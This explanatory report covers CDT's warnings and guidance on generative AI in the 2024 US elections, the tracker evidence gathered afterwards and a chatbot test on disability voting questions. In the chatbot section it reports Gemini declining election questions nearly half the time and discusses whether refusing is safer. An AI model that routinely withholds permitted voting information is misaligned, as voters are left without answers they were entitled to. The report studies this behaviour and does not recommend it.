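# Isabel Linzer on generative AI and the 2024 elections: warnings, advice to election officials, and what happened

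## Before the vote: what Linzer and CDT expected AI to do to the 2024 elections

Isabel Linzer studies elections and technology at the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a nonpartisan nonprofit in Washington that has worked on civil liberties and digital policy since 1994. Much of Linzer's recent work is about how generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video from a user's instructions, affects voters and the offices that run elections. The subject drew a lot of attention in 2024, when over 80 countries with more than half of the world's population held elections (CDT, 2024). The boom in widely available AI tools had begun only the year before, and people called 2024 the "First AI Election". The Atlantic Council (2024) quoted a Washington Post headline from that April: "AI deepfakes threaten to upend global elections. No one can stop them."

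Linzer came to the topic through foreign elections and human rights, and has degrees in public policy, government and French. At Freedom House, a US organisation that rates countries on political rights and civil liberties, Linzer led Election Watch for the Digital Age, a project on how elections, the internet and human rights interact worldwide, according to Just Security's author page *Isabel Linzer*. Before that, Linzer supported election observers in Liberia in 2017. At CDT, Linzer was an elections and democracy fellow in March 2025 and later a policy analyst, the title listed on Lawfare's page *Isabel Linzer*.

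Others wrote much of what CDT published on AI before the 2024 vote. Tim Harper, who leads CDT's Elections and Democracy Project and earlier worked on election policy at Meta, wrote its main brief for AI companies, *Election Integrity Recommendations for Generative AI Developers* (2024). CDT published other texts without naming an author. In late October 2024, Linzer and Harper wrote an article about Georgia, in which AI plays a fairly small part.

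### Who runs American elections

States run elections in the United States. The federal government offers support but sets few rules, according to The Cipher Brief's *How 2024 Battleground States Are Preparing for AI Election Threats*, so states' preparations for AI varied widely. Election officials in counties and towns do most of the daily work of running the voting, counting the ballots and certifying (formally approving) the results.

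Many of these offices are small. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *The ASD AI Election Security Handbook* (2024), the typical local official is a woman over 50 without a college degree, and she is less likely than her predecessors to have long experience in the job. Her duties now include defending against foreign governments and conspiracy theorists, often with little or no extra money.

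An election official's website may also be a weak point. CDT found in 2022 that only one in four official election websites used the .gov domain, which the federal government manages. The others used addresses such as .com, which a stranger can imitate by registering something similar. Most Americans still broadly trust election officials, but those officials have no effective way to reach their voters, as Montellaro reported for Politico. People worried that a convincing fake could exploit that trust and that the real official might struggle to respond.

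### Two recordings that made the fears concrete

Experts had warned about deepfakes since at least the mid to late 2010s. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, image or video in which a real person appears to say or do something they did not. A cheapfake gets a similar result with ordinary editing or a false caption. Two audio clips, one Slovak and one American, strengthened the warnings.

The Slovak clip appeared in September 2023, two days before a parliamentary election. Vandenbroeck writes in *Generative Artificial Intelligence* that it seemed to capture a party leader and a journalist discussing how to rig the vote. The party leader, one of the main contenders, lost. Some commentators concluded that the clip had cost him the election, and the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, wrote that it may have tipped the result.

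That inference is weak. To show that the fake clip made the candidate lose, somebody would have to know how many voters heard it, how many believed it and how many of those changed their vote or stayed at home. *Adaptation and Innovation* (Linzer, Zommer and Vesteinsson, 2025), a CDT report for which Linzer wrote the introduction, treated the claim that the clip had changed the result as speculation. Simon and Altay (2025) argued more generally in *Don't Panic (Yet)* that people had overestimated AI's influence on election outcomes. The clip did show that somebody was willing to release a fake during a national election, and to time it so that the victim had almost no chance to reply.

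The American case is better documented. On the eve of New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, voters received robocalls (automated phone calls) in what sounded like President Joe Biden's voice. Biden's supporters were running a write-in campaign, and the voice urged people to stay out of it and "save your vote" for the general election. In fact, people who vote in a primary can still vote in November. The Fulcrum reported that the message also said voting in the primary "only enables the Republicans in their quest to elect Donald Trump."

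A political operative later admitted to commissioning the calls. The audio, made with voice-cloning software that imitates a particular person's speech, reportedly cost $1 and took less than 20 minutes to produce. The Brennan Center's *Preparing to Fight AI-Backed Voter Suppression* (2024) describes the calls as the first known use of voice cloning at significant scale to deter Americans from voting.

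The Federal Communications Commission ruled in February 2024 that existing limits on artificial voices in robocalls apply to AI-generated voices. In September it fined the operative, Steve Kramer, $6 million, but a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025.

The price is the important number because imitating a president convincingly used to require a skilled impressionist, though operatives had misled voters with robocalls long before AI. We can't tell from this how many people stayed home because of the calls.

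### The warnings

In July 2023, before either recording was made, CDT set out its concerns in the unsigned *Comments to President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology Working Group* (2023), which it sent to a panel that advised the White House. A newsletter from August 2024, also unsigned, added warnings for election officials. Other organisations filled in details that CDT left out. Two terms recur in these sources: misinformation, which is false information in general, and disinformation, which is false information spread on purpose.

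1. Someone fakes an image or recording of people interfering with an election, for instance a worker shredding ballots or a technician altering a voting machine. CDT put this to officials in its August 2024 newsletter. Election workers are good targets because they are obscure, Montellaro explained: viewers know how Biden looks and sounds and may notice something off, while almost nobody could say the same of a state election director. The faker never has to touch a ballot. It is enough that people who see the video stop believing the count, and perhaps threaten the person in it. There was a precedent without AI in a ballot-shredding hoax during Kentucky's 2019 election, which Protect Democracy's *How generative AI could make existing election threats even worse* (2023) treats as a forerunner of such deepfakes.

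2. Someone impersonates an election official. The audience might be voters, who hear a familiar office announce that a polling place has closed. It might also be election staff, who get an email or call that seems to come from the state and asks for a password or orders a change of procedure. CDT noted in 2023 that faked voices had already fooled senior government officials, and it pointed to the easily copied websites. The Brennan Center's *Artificial Intelligence and Election Security* (2023) covers impersonation and forged election documents at more length. Not everyone found all of this plausible. When the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, ran exercises in five states, officials thought fake instructions from the state an unlikely threat, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Preparing for Artificial Intelligence and Other Challenges to Election Administration*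 (2024).

3. Voters get false information about when, where or how to vote. CDT's examples from before the AI boom were robocalls with incorrect claims about mail-in voting, aimed at Black voters, and misleading text messages about a Kansas ballot initiative in 2022. People can often spot such messages by their generic wording, bad grammar or mechanical voice, and CDT expected generative AI to remove those clues. There is also a route that needs no villain, because a voter can simply ask a chatbot and get a wrong answer. CDT (2024) put questions about voting with a disability to five major chatbots and concluded that they were likely to spread misinformation that could keep people from voting.

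4. A campaign of disinformation reaches many small groups at once, with a different message for each. The old constraint was labour, since somebody had to write every version, and a language model removes most of it. CDT expected "hyper-targeted campaigns at unprecedented scale". The falsehoods could concern anything, including candidates or supposed fraud. Of all the warnings this may be the hardest to check, because a message that only a few hundred people receive leaves little public trace.

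5. Someone uses AI to write large numbers of public records requests and administrative complaints. Freedom of information laws let people demand documents from a government office, and staff have to deal with the demands whether or not the sender has any use for the answer. Election deniers had already worked this out. States United's *Artificial Intelligence and the 2024 Election*, a set of suggestions for election officials, traces the use of records requests against election offices back to 2020 and tells them to expect AI-fuelled volume. What the office loses is staff time, in the weeks when it has least to spare.

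6. A deepfake of a candidate comes out in the last days of voting or just before a debate, when there is little time to correct it. CDT passed on this warning from other experts in July 2023. The Slovak recording fitted it closely two months later.

7. People stop believing authentic material. If anything might be fake, a politician caught on tape can call the tape fake, an advantage known as the liar's dividend. CDT's concern was wider than politicians: it wrote that journalists, whistleblowers and human rights defenders already faced higher hurdles in establishing their credibility.

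8. After Election Day, foreign governments and domestic election deniers use a real dispute about procedure to persuade voters that the count was crooked. This is the warning that Linzer signed, with Harper.

Almost none of the threats on this list are new kinds of attack. AI mostly makes old ones cheaper, faster or more convincing, so Protect Democracy called it an amplifier of threats rather than a new root cause. The list also contains no prediction that AI would alter vote totals. The Bipartisan Policy Center judged that many of the threats were communication problems rather than weaknesses in the electoral process.

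CDT also hedged, saying that officials "may face" deepfakes and that AI "could" generate records requests. A year with few such incidents can't strictly refute warnings worded that way, but it can show whether the threat deserved the attention it got, which is more useful to know for an office with four employees and a fixed budget.

### What Linzer and Harper expected in Georgia

The eighth warning came from a dispute over a Georgia election rule. In September 2024 the State Election Board approved a rule requiring local officials to count by hand the number of ballots cast on Election Day, which the board said would enhance election integrity. Courts blocked the rule for the November election, partly because thousands of poll workers would have had a new task without training and many more people would have handled the ballots.

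Less than two weeks before the election, Linzer and Harper argued in Just Security's *Courts Blocked Georgia's Hand-Count Rule, But Risk of Election Misinformation Remains* that the harm had already happened. The attempt to pass the rule suggested to voters that the existing count needed fixing, and blocking it let conspiracy theorists claim that judges had prevented a check on fraud. The board had given people spreading rumours a real event to point to, in a state where false claims about the 2020 count were still circulating.

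Linzer and Harper expected foreign governments to spread stories about Georgia's hand count. US intelligence agencies had assessed that foreign actors would concentrate on undermining trust after Election Day, especially where a result was close. Microsoft had also described an Iranian operation that supplied content to fake news sites, including one called "Savannah Time" that posed as a Georgia publication. Linzer and Harper wrote that stories about the hand count were likely to surface in the days after the polls closed if the Georgia result was close or disputed.

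Linzer and Harper list generative AI among several things that had threatened voters' access to reliable information, along with cyberattacks, disinformation campaigns and cuts in moderation by online platforms. They asked AI developers and social media companies to prepare answers to false stories about the count, but nearly all of their argument would stand without AI. Giving AI this small a role seems right on the evidence they had, because in 2020, with almost no generative AI in use, false claims of fraud by public figures had been enough to incite the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. They also conceded that past foreign influence operations had had limited impact, and that the full effect of those in 2020 remained difficult to measure.

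### What the technology companies promised

In February 2024, a group of companies announced their main collective promise, the AI Elections Accord, at the Munich Security Conference. Twenty-seven companies eventually signed the accord, a voluntary one-year commitment to act against "deceptive AI election content". Linzer and colleagues list improved detection and provenance among its methods. Detection means identifying a file as AI-made after the fact. Provenance is technical information attached to a file that shows where it came from and how it was altered.

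The accord covered convincing AI-generated audio, video and images that fake candidates, election officials and other important figures in an election, or that mislead voters about when, where and how to vote. This included faked officials, spoken or visual false voting instructions, and last-minute deepfakes. The accord did not cover written text, which excluded machine-written records requests, phishing emails and most of the material a targeted disinformation campaign would use.

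Even for audio and images, the methods had known weaknesses. In 2023, CDT had described the tools for detecting AI-made content as largely ineffective. It thought watermarks, hidden signals that a developer builds into everything its system produces, were more promising. A person who wants to deceive can avoid them by switching to open-source software that adds none, but CDT still favoured them because it thought they would catch a significant amount of material.

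Some companies also acted on their own. Google restricted what its Gemini chatbot would answer about elections, and OpenAI announced that, ahead of certain elections, ChatGPT would send people who asked about voting to outside sources. These steps addressed CDT's concern about wrong answers, at least for people who used those two products. They were less help to a county clerk rebutting a fake video, since a company might label or remove the video but someone still had to tell voters what had really happened.

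## During 2024: what election officials were advised to do

Linzer does not appear to have signed any guidance to election officials in 2024. In the Georgia article, Linzer and Harper addressed their requests to technology companies instead. CDT did advise officials that year. In one sentence of its unsigned August newsletter, CDT wrote that it was training officials across the country and urging them to build channels that voters trust and to tighten their cybersecurity.

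CDT and the Center for Tech and Civic Life, a nonprofit that trains election offices, built three cybersecurity courses in response to cyber incidents in 2016 (Center for Tech and Civic Life, 2020). The courses date from 2018, about five years before the AI boom. The first, *Cybersecurity 101*, covers terminology, types of threat and stronger login practices. CDT also contributed to the center's *Combating Election Misinformation*, which teaches officials to recognise false information and plan their communications against it.

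Other organisations published more of the practical detail. Harris, Norden and colleagues (2024) wrote the fullest guide, *How Election Officials Can Identify, Prepare for, and Respond to AI Threats*, for the Brennan Center, the Institute for the Future and the Elections Group, a team of specialists that supports election offices. The Bipartisan Policy Center and States United covered many of the same topics.

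### Websites and passwords

The simplest way for an election office to make sure voters know where to check information is to use a .gov web address. Only verified American government bodies can register one, so voters who see it know that the site is not an impostor's. The office still can't stop a stranger from cloning its director's voice, but the address helps against impersonated officials and false voting instructions (warnings 2 and 3 in the list above). It also gives the office a credible place to answer a fake video of its staff (warning 1).

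Harper made this case for CDT in Route Fifty's *Elections offices slowly turn to .gov domain in the fight against misinformation* (2024). The same article describes a rumour in Coconino County, Arizona, that anyone in the state could vote there with a federal-only ballot, even if registered in another county. The county posted a correction on its .gov site, and Route Fifty credited the address with helping to quell the rumour. This is plausible but hard to check, and the address only helps voters who look at it and know what .gov means.

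Election offices were slow to adopt .gov domains. CDT found that one in four election websites used them in 2022, and the Bipartisan Policy Center put the share at 31% in 2024. The country has more than 7,000 election offices, according to StateScoop's *Election offices are slowly adopting .gov domains, report finds*, so nearly 5,000 were still without one. The federal government had waived the $400 fee in 2021, but there were other obstacles. The Bipartisan Policy Center found that some offices have no technical staff, some share a website that the county controls, and some would have to repaint the address on their vehicles. Others told its researchers that a contractor had finished the switch in a couple of weeks.

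Multi-factor authentication protects the office's accounts by requiring a password and something else to log in, such as a code from a phone app or a fingerprint. If a scammer gets a password out of a worker (warning 2), the password alone won't open the voter database. Harris and colleagues want it on social media accounts too, since somebody who takes over an office's real account doesn't need to imitate it. Security experts had recommended all this for years, and the Brennan Center wrote in 2023 that some jurisdictions still needed to expand their use of it.

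### A call to close the polls early

A second login step does not protect against a fraudulent phone call. The Brennan Center described a scenario it had tested with officials in Arizona. On a busy Election Day, a local official gets a call that seems to come from the secretary of state, who is the chief election officer in most states. The caller says a court has ordered the polls to close an hour early.

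The voice sounds right, and few subordinates would argue with a court order. If the official obeys, people who arrive in the last hour will find the doors locked and may not get to vote. The Brennan Center advises officials to take a breath and call the secretary of state's office back.

This works because the faker controls only the incoming call. The voice, the story and the number on the screen may all be false, but the official already has the real office's number on a list. When the official calls that number, the staff there will know of no court order, and the polls stay open. The number has to be one the official already had, because one supplied by the caller could lead back to the faker. The official doesn't have to judge whether the voice sounded synthetic, which is getting harder as voice cloning improves.

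Harris and colleagues describe a version in which a cloned voice leaves a voicemail telling workers to keep the polls open for an extra hour. This version may be more believable, because courts do sometimes extend voting hours. Harris and colleagues recommend a dedicated number that staff and polling place captains can call about any unusual or urgent order. Colleagues can also agree on a code word in person and ask for it on the phone, or confirm a request through a different channel. Once the office has established that the voicemail is fake, it should save the recording, alert its lawyer and the FBI, and announce the correct hours.

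The officials who told the Bipartisan Policy Center that fake state instructions were unlikely said that major policy changes don't arrive by personal phone call, and some said they would check with colleagues in a group chat first. They thought it more likely that somebody would impersonate a local official in a call to temporary poll workers. Their reasoning fits policy changes better than emergencies, and a worker hired for the day probably isn't in the group chat. Those workers therefore need the call-back number too, and somebody has to answer it when the office is busiest.

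### Preparing voters, reporters and police

Prebunking means warning people about a likely falsehood, and giving them the correct facts, before they encounter it. Harris and colleagues suggest an official "rumor control" page for stories that recur every election, such as the rumor that immigration officers are waiting at polling places.

Election offices can help counter a faked video of ballot tampering by explaining their routine procedures in advance. An office might explain that a Democrat and a Republican must handle ballots together, and that staff store old ballots apart from current ones. If a clip then shows one worker shredding a pile of ballots, reporters can look up the procedures and see that the clip contradicts them. These explanations also help after Election Day, when people exploit a real dispute about the count (warning 8), because an explanation given before the dispute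 looks less like an excuse.

It is unclear how well this works. As evidence that it does, participants in the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercises cited 2020, when officials warned that absentee ballots would take time to process and that results might come late. That is weak evidence, since late-counted ballots still became a main theme of the fraud claims. States United told officials to warn voters about AI fakes, but also cautioned that repeating a falsehood to refute it may do more harm than good. David Triplett, the elections manager of Ramsey County, Minnesota, wondered in an interview with the Brennan Center whether all the talk of AI's power was making people more paranoid about elections. Voters who have learned that any recording may be fake can also dismiss real ones (warning 7).

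Marking authentic material is a partial defense against fakes. States United suggested digital signatures, which let people check that an image or video came from the election office and has not been altered. The Bipartisan Policy Center proposed prioritizing watermarks on official communications over watermarks on AI-generated content. Election offices want their material to be marked, while people making fakes do not. The Brennan Center thought the public and even some officials might find such tools hard to understand.

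Most offices also need other people to spread their corrections. Harris and colleagues advise officials to introduce themselves to local reporters long before the election, so that a reporter who receives a suspicious clip knows whom to call. They also suggest practising until the office can post a message to its website and all its accounts within 30 minutes. Participants in the Bipartisan Policy Center's exercises put more weight on investigating first, because a hasty denial that proves wrong can do more damage than a delay. An office could follow both pieces of advice by quickly posting that it is investigating.

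The agreement with the police covers threats and posts that call people to an armed protest. Officials share the locations and hours of their polling places with them beforehand, and agree on who responds to what.

Relationships with technology companies were harder to establish. One participant had to submit identification to Facebook five times before it verified the office's account. CDT made a separate set of 22 recommendations to AI developers, which Harper wrote in July 2024. They include directing users to authoritative voting information, embedding watermarks in generated media and opening channels of communication with election administrators.

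### Records requests in bulk

Activists had often sent the same records request to many offices at once. This was a nuisance, but a state office could draft one answer for all the offices. A shared answer no longer works when activists use AI, which can word a thousand requests differently and spread them over many topics (warning 5).

The advice is meant to help election offices limit and sort large volumes of document requests. Harris and colleagues recommend adding a CAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from software, to the web forms that receive requests, with alternatives for people with disabilities. The Brennan Center acknowledged in 2023 that AI was getting better at passing such tests, but thought any measure that might reduce the volume was worthwhile. Offices can also publish commonly requested documents before anyone asks. Hawaii keeps a central store of local responses, which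 also lets officials produce the original if someone circulates a doctored copy.

Officials in the five-state exercises thought a flood of AI-written complaints was likely, and some already had ways to handle complaints. One sent them to a special inbox and answered them in batches. Some small offices put their other work first when complaints looked coordinated.

This advice does little to counter a last-minute deepfake of a candidate (warning 6). Officials in the exercises declined to respond to such deepfakes, because ruling on whether campaign material is true would make them look partisan. An election office also can't easily correct targeted messages that it never sees (warning 4).

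The organisations agreed on most of this advice. All of them recommended trusted channels and better cybersecurity, the two things CDT mentioned in August. CDT added its courses and its 2022 count of .gov addresses, which gave others a baseline. The call-back number, the code word and the procedures for records requests come from other organisations' published guidance.

### The exercises in Arizona and five other states

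Several of these recommendations came from tabletop exercises, in which people work through an invented crisis. Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, held one on December 15 and 16, 2023, with the three organisations behind the guide by Harris and colleagues. Participants came from 14 of the state's 15 counties, and most were in ten teams of eight to ten people, with each team running a made-up county.

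Each team got a budget for protective measures, deliberately too small to buy them all. In the attacks that followed, AI-written emails and texts asked for county passwords, a faked state official ordered polling places to stay open, and fake photos appeared to show an election official involved in a crime. The organisers used only free or cheap tools. They mostly waited until the end of the second day to reveal what was fake, but by then many participants were already asking callers for credentials and checking claims in group chats they had set up with the state and the police.

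It is encouraging that people learned to be suspicious within two days, though constant attack for that long would make most people suspicious. The exercise can't show whether the protective measures work, because the organisers assumed they do. A team that bought anti-phishing training no longer faced the phishing attack, whereas in a real office somebody who has taken the training may still click on the link.

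The Bipartisan Policy Center ran its exercises between April and July 2024 in Georgia, Pennsylvania, Michigan, North Carolina and Ohio. They were more like structured discussions. One team played election officials, and another played journalists, technology companies and other outsiders. A third could assume it had unlimited resources, and a fourth invented new problems, which the organisers introduced halfway through.

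Participants found some response to every scenario, though several responses depended on a judge acting quickly. The main lesson was that officials should get to know reporters, police, community leaders and colleagues before they need them. One participant planned to respond to false rumours in Spanish by going straight to the priest at the local Hispanic Catholic church. Many of the most alarming scenarios barely involved AI. In one, somebody puts ballots dusted with baking soda into drop boxes, and the count stops until a laboratory or the police can rule out a dangerous substance.

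Because so little of the threat was new, both sets of organisers advised officials to build on their existing plans rather than start again. This advice is fairly safe to follow, since a call-back number or a second login step is useful even if no deepfake arrives. For the same reason, it is hard to show that the advice stopped attacks that used AI in particular.

### What offices could manage

Arizona did the most. By the summer of 2024 it had held three AI exercises, one of them with journalists, and planned three more for law enforcement, according to The Cipher Brief. North Carolina added misinformation to its emergency exercises, in which only a few counties take part, and sometimes covered AI in its twice-monthly meetings with staff from all 100 counties. Pennsylvania trained its press staff to spot AI-generated material. State governments did all of this, so these examples reveal little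 about how many county and town offices set up a code word or rehearsed a correction.

Many election offices had almost no staff to carry out this advice. Nearly half have at most one full-time employee, and nearly a third have none, according to the Brennan Center. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, offered free training sessions of 30 to 90 minutes each, part of a federal effort that the government later cut back. But a part-time clerk who follows the whole guide by Harris and colleagues must also find time to meet reporters, police, a lawyer and community groups, secure every account, search regularly for impostors and rehearse. The Alliance for Securing Democracy pointed out that officials had already had to become communications specialists after 2000, cybersecurity experts after 2016 and a source of public health guidance in 2020.

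Election offices also lose the benefit of training when trained officials leave. Connecticut Public (2025), citing Bipartisan Policy Center research, reported that about two in five of the local officials who ran the 2020 election had left before the 2024 cycle. But new chief officials had worked in elections for eight years on average, which limited the loss of experience.

The Elections & Voting Information Center's *2024 EVIC LEO Report* (2026), based on a survey of over 650 local officials, describes running the 2024 election as relatively uneventful compared with past ones. This makes the advice harder to judge, because an office could have had a quiet year whether it had rehearsed for months or done nothing.

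## After the vote: what the tracking projects recorded and which warnings came true

In August 2024, CDT promised that after the year's elections it would review how AI threats had developed in different countries. Much of that review came out in March 2025 as *Adaptation and Innovation*, by Linzer and colleagues. Laura Zommer wrote the chapter on Mexico, and Kian Vesteinsson wrote the one on Taiwan. Linzer edited it and wrote a case study of the people who had spent 2024 collecting examples of AI use in elections.

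Linzer picked eight prominent incident trackers, which are public databases that record individual uses of AI in politics or elections. She read what each had published and interviewed the teams behind seven of them (all but WIRED's) between November 26 and December 17, 2024. Fifteen experts took part. Linzer collected no new incidents, so this is second-hand evidence about the elections from people describing their own work, though they had probably looked at more examples than almost anybody else.

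### Four counts of different things

Linzer gives totals for four of the trackers, as they stood when the case study was written up.

| Project | What one entry is | Coverage | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance Institute, a technology policy group | A news article about AI in the election | United States | Over 46,500 |
| Purdue University | A political deepfake or cheapfake, or a real item that somebody called fake | Politics in general | Over 700 |
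| German Marshall Fund, a think tank | A deepfake in an election, deceptive or not | Worldwide | Fewer than 200 |
| DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team | A case of foreign interference | 2024 US election | 90, of which 39 involved generative AI |

It makes no sense to add these counts up, because the fake Biden robocall could account for hundreds of articles in the first database and a single entry in another. The Abundance Institute used an automated service to gather articles that matched its search terms, and it told Linzer that the results contained noise.

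Comparing the totals isn't informative either. Purdue has several times as many entries as the German Marshall Fund, but its count includes ordinary photo edits and material unrelated to elections.

DFRLab found AI in about 43% of known foreign interference cases, though AI may have been one method among several in any of them. This figure looks the most informative because it is a share, but it doesn't measure what fraction of the false material that voters saw came from AI.

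The other four trackers don't supply that fraction either. WIRED and Rest of World, a technology news site, published selected examples from around the world. The AI Incident Database covers harmful AI in every field, from healthcare to self-driving cars. The AI Political Archive, which New York University (NYU) runs with two partners, collects political advertisements and social media posts.

### Mostly satire and memes

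Much of what the trackers recorded was satire, memes and openly unrealistic images. The Purdue team had not expected so much satire, or so much material that flattered candidates. Rest of World's researchers rarely found anything "actually intended to deceive". The NYU team found that the press had already reported most of the bad uses, and its own searches mainly turned up harmless ones.

The NYU finding makes the others more convincing. Reporters are more likely to cover a sinister deepfake than a dull one, so a database built from press coverage should overstate the share of deception. If such databases still contain this much satire, deception was probably a small part of the AI material that circulated in public.

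The researchers mostly agreed that people had overstated the risk, though several feared that people would now underestimate it. Zommer similarly concluded that AI was less important in Mexico than many had predicted, although fakes did affect some candidates, particularly in local races. In *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI*, Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues (2025) also concluded that the worst cases had not happened in the United States, but that some uses of AI in 2024 might only come to light months or years later.

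Whether AI harmed the US election is more contested. A week after the vote, the Abundance Institute said it had found "no evidence that generative AI negatively affected the process or the outcome". The NYU team told Linzer that the effect was unknown. In *When it comes to understanding AI's impact on elections*, published in March 2025, team members Brennen, Sanderson and de la Puerta blamed limited data, gaps in research and poor disclosure in political advertising.

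Both statements can be true, since neither team had evidence of harm. The teams differ on how much the lack of evidence proves, which I think depends on the size of the harm.

Reporters would have widely covered a deepfake that swung a presidential election, so the absence of one from 46,500 articles is good evidence that it didn't happen. But they might have missed a fake that kept a few hundred people at home in one county. Both teams also have a stake in the question. The Abundance Institute has used its data in arguments to regulators about AI disclosure rules, and the NYU researchers want companies to release more data.

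### What the trackers could not see

Researchers had lost much of their access to social media data. Twitter, now X, ended free access for outside software in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for following what spread on its platforms, in August 2024. In 2020 DFRLab had scored foreign interference partly by how many people engaged with it on Facebook, Reddit and Twitter, but it had to drop that score in 2024. NYU's researchers sometimes had to scroll through a company's library of political advertisements by hand. Because the companies already hold the data, Zeve Sanderson of NYU told Linzer, "I wish no one needed to create their own database at all."

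Researchers also had trouble establishing that something was AI-made. Public detection tools for images are unreliable and sometimes contradict each other, and audio and text are even harder to check. The Purdue team accepted some uncertainty in its labels, while the German Marshall Fund mostly relied on journalists, academics and fact-checkers to make the determination.

That reliance on the press matters most for CDT's warnings. Five of the projects invited the public to report incidents but received few or no reports. A strange email to a county clerk was therefore very unlikely to be recorded in any of these databases unless a reporter heard about it. The trackers document prominent fakes well but are poor evidence of what happened inside election offices.

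### Chatbots and voting with a disability

Wrong answers that chatbots give voters in private are just as hard to track, but researchers can ask the chatbots the same questions. Linzer, Aboulafia and Harper (2024) did this for CDT in *Generating Confusion* on July 18, 2024. Linzer therefore co-wrote the warning about false voting information (warning 3) as well as the one about Georgia.

They wrote 77 questions with advice from disability rights organisations. In two of them, a wheelchair user in Birmingham, Alabama, asks about voting from a car. Software from Proof News, a journalism outlet, sent the questions to five models: Mixtral 8x7B, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 2. At least one election specialist and one specialist in disability and technology reviewed each answer. The percentages below exclude the questions written to imitate people trying to cause harm.

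Reviewers found at least one fault in 61% of the answers. More than a third contained incorrect information, and a quarter could have discouraged or prevented somebody from voting. The rates of incorrect information were:

- Llama 2: 59%, from only 22 answers, because the software often failed
- Mixtral: 43%
- Claude 3 Opus: 40%
- GPT-4: 35%
- Gemini 1.5 Pro: 26%

Gemini's rate was low because, under Google's restrictions on election answers, it gave no substantive answer 49% of the time. The reviewers counted this as a fault, since the voter still lacks the information, but they acknowledged that declining may be safer than guessing, especially with a referral to a reliable source. This makes the 61% figure hard to interpret, as does the breadth of the "incorrect" category, which ranges from a broken link to a false rule. The more useful figure is the quarter of answers that could have led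 someone to lose their vote.

Some of those errors were serious. GPT-4 responded that Louisiana does not provide absentee ballots electronically, although voters with disabilities there can get them by email. It listed all 50 states as allowing curbside voting, in which a poll worker brings the ballot outside, when only 27 states and Washington, DC, did. A voter who relies on that answer may not learn that curbside voting is unavailable until Election Day, too late to arrange another way to vote. Mixtral cited a "Military Postal Voting Act" that does not exist.

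Linzer and colleagues described the limits of their test. They queried the models through an interface for software developers, so they may have missed warnings that ordinary users saw. Some of the models already had newer versions. The subject was also unusually difficult because the rules vary so much by state. But the AI Democracy Projects had found similar problems with more general election questions in February 2024, when it judged half of the answers from five chatbots inaccurate. Outside of testing, X's chatbot Grok wrongly told users after Biden withdrew that it was too late for Kamala Harris to replace him on the ballot in several states.

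Nobody knows how many voters acted on such answers. In a 2023 poll, 14% of American adults said they were at least somewhat likely to use AI for information about the presidential election. The five models are now long out of date, so their error rates are little guide to those of current models. The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* points out that chatbots that search the web can still go wrong in other ways, such as by relying on a rewritten news story that omits a disputed detail.

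### What campaigns did with AI

Campaigns had the money, staff and motive to fake their opponents. *Promise and Peril* (2025), by Dean Jackson and Tim Harper, draws on 20 interviews, rather than news coverage, to examine how campaigns used AI. Jackson and Harper conducted the interviews between October and December 2024, half before the election and half after it, with consultants and AI vendors from both parties, people in the technology industry and others.

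They concluded that most misuse of AI had not come from campaigns. Campaign staff used it behind the scenes to analyse data and to draft fundraising messages, canvassing scripts and text in particular varieties of Spanish. The public experiments were odd rather than sinister. Three unsuccessful presidential candidates, Francis Suarez, Dean Phillips and Robert F. Kennedy Jr., offered voters chatbot versions of themselves. OpenAI suspended the Phillips and Kennedy chatbots, and Kennedy's came back with another company's model. Shamaine Daniels, who lost her race in Pennsylvania, used a fully synthetic robocaller.

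Harper explained in Route Fifty's *AI's elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) that campaign staff and consultants held back mainly because they believed voters would punish a candidate who made deepfakes, and less because of the law.

Twenty interviews can't establish how common misuse was, and a consultant who had commissioned a malicious fake would be unlikely to admit it. Panditharatne and colleagues report that some campaigns used deepfakes to imitate politicians and make misleading advertisements. Fear of being caught is easier to believe as the explanation for the restraint, because it is an unflattering motive. Jackson and Harper also write that AI threats did not affect the outcomes of US elections. Their interviews can't show that, and NYU's "unknown" is the safer position on small effects.

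Much of what campaigns do with AI leaves nothing for a tracker to record. After interviews in early 2024, Jackson and Martin (2024) argued in *Forget Deepfakes* that AI's greatest effect on politics might come from "listening", meaning the analysis of what people say. Use has since grown. In a March 2026 survey of 213 members of the American Association of Political Consultants, nearly six in ten said they used AI daily, though that figure doesn't show how many used it to deceive (AAPC, 2026).

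### The eight warnings against the record

The fake that most closely matched CDT's warning about election workers (warning 1) seems to have been made without AI. In October 2024, the FBI and two other federal agencies attributed to Russia a video that appeared to show someone tearing up ballots in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. Its makers apparently staged it with a real person.

There seems to be no public, confirmed case of anyone using AI to pass as an American election official in 2024 (warning 2). Arizona's secretary of state, Adrian Fontes, released a well-known deepfake of himself to show voters how convincing a fake could be, as The Independent's *Arizona official uses deepfake version of himself to warn voters* (2024) reported. The fake state officials that the Bipartisan Policy Center described were part of rehearsals.

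Ordinary impersonation continued. Election offices reported cyber incidents to a shared national centre, the EI-ISAC, whose *2024 Election Threat Landscape* (2024) describes a pattern much like that of earlier elections. Spam and phishing were reported most often. Many of the messages were generic and also went to other industries, while some impersonated people or organisations the recipient knew. Recipients can't tell from a well-written phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it, so AI may have played a part that nobody noticed. R Street Institute's *AI and the 2024 Election Series Part IV* notes an increase in attacks that flood election websites with traffic, but describes the techniques as familiar.

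The same difficulty applies to AI-written records requests (warning 5). Protect Democracy and others had forecast them, but there seems to be no documented flood of them from 2024. Clerks have little reason to report such requests, and none of the eight tracking projects was designed to count them.

Politicians did dismiss real material as fake (warning 7). In August 2024 Donald Trump claimed that Harris had used AI to invent a crowd at her plane, although thousands of people had been there. Jackson and Conroy (2024) point out in *Apocalypse later?* that this differs a little from the usual liar's dividend, since Trump was denying an opponent's popularity rather than escaping blame. Mark Robinson, a candidate for governor of North Carolina, came closer to the usual version when he strongly implied that AI was behind reports of his racist comments online.

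The last column of the table rates the evidence, not the seriousness of the threat.

| Warning | What happened in the United States in 2024 | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fake footage of election interference | Russia's ballot-tearing video, apparently staged without AI | Strong for the tactic; no confirmed AI case |
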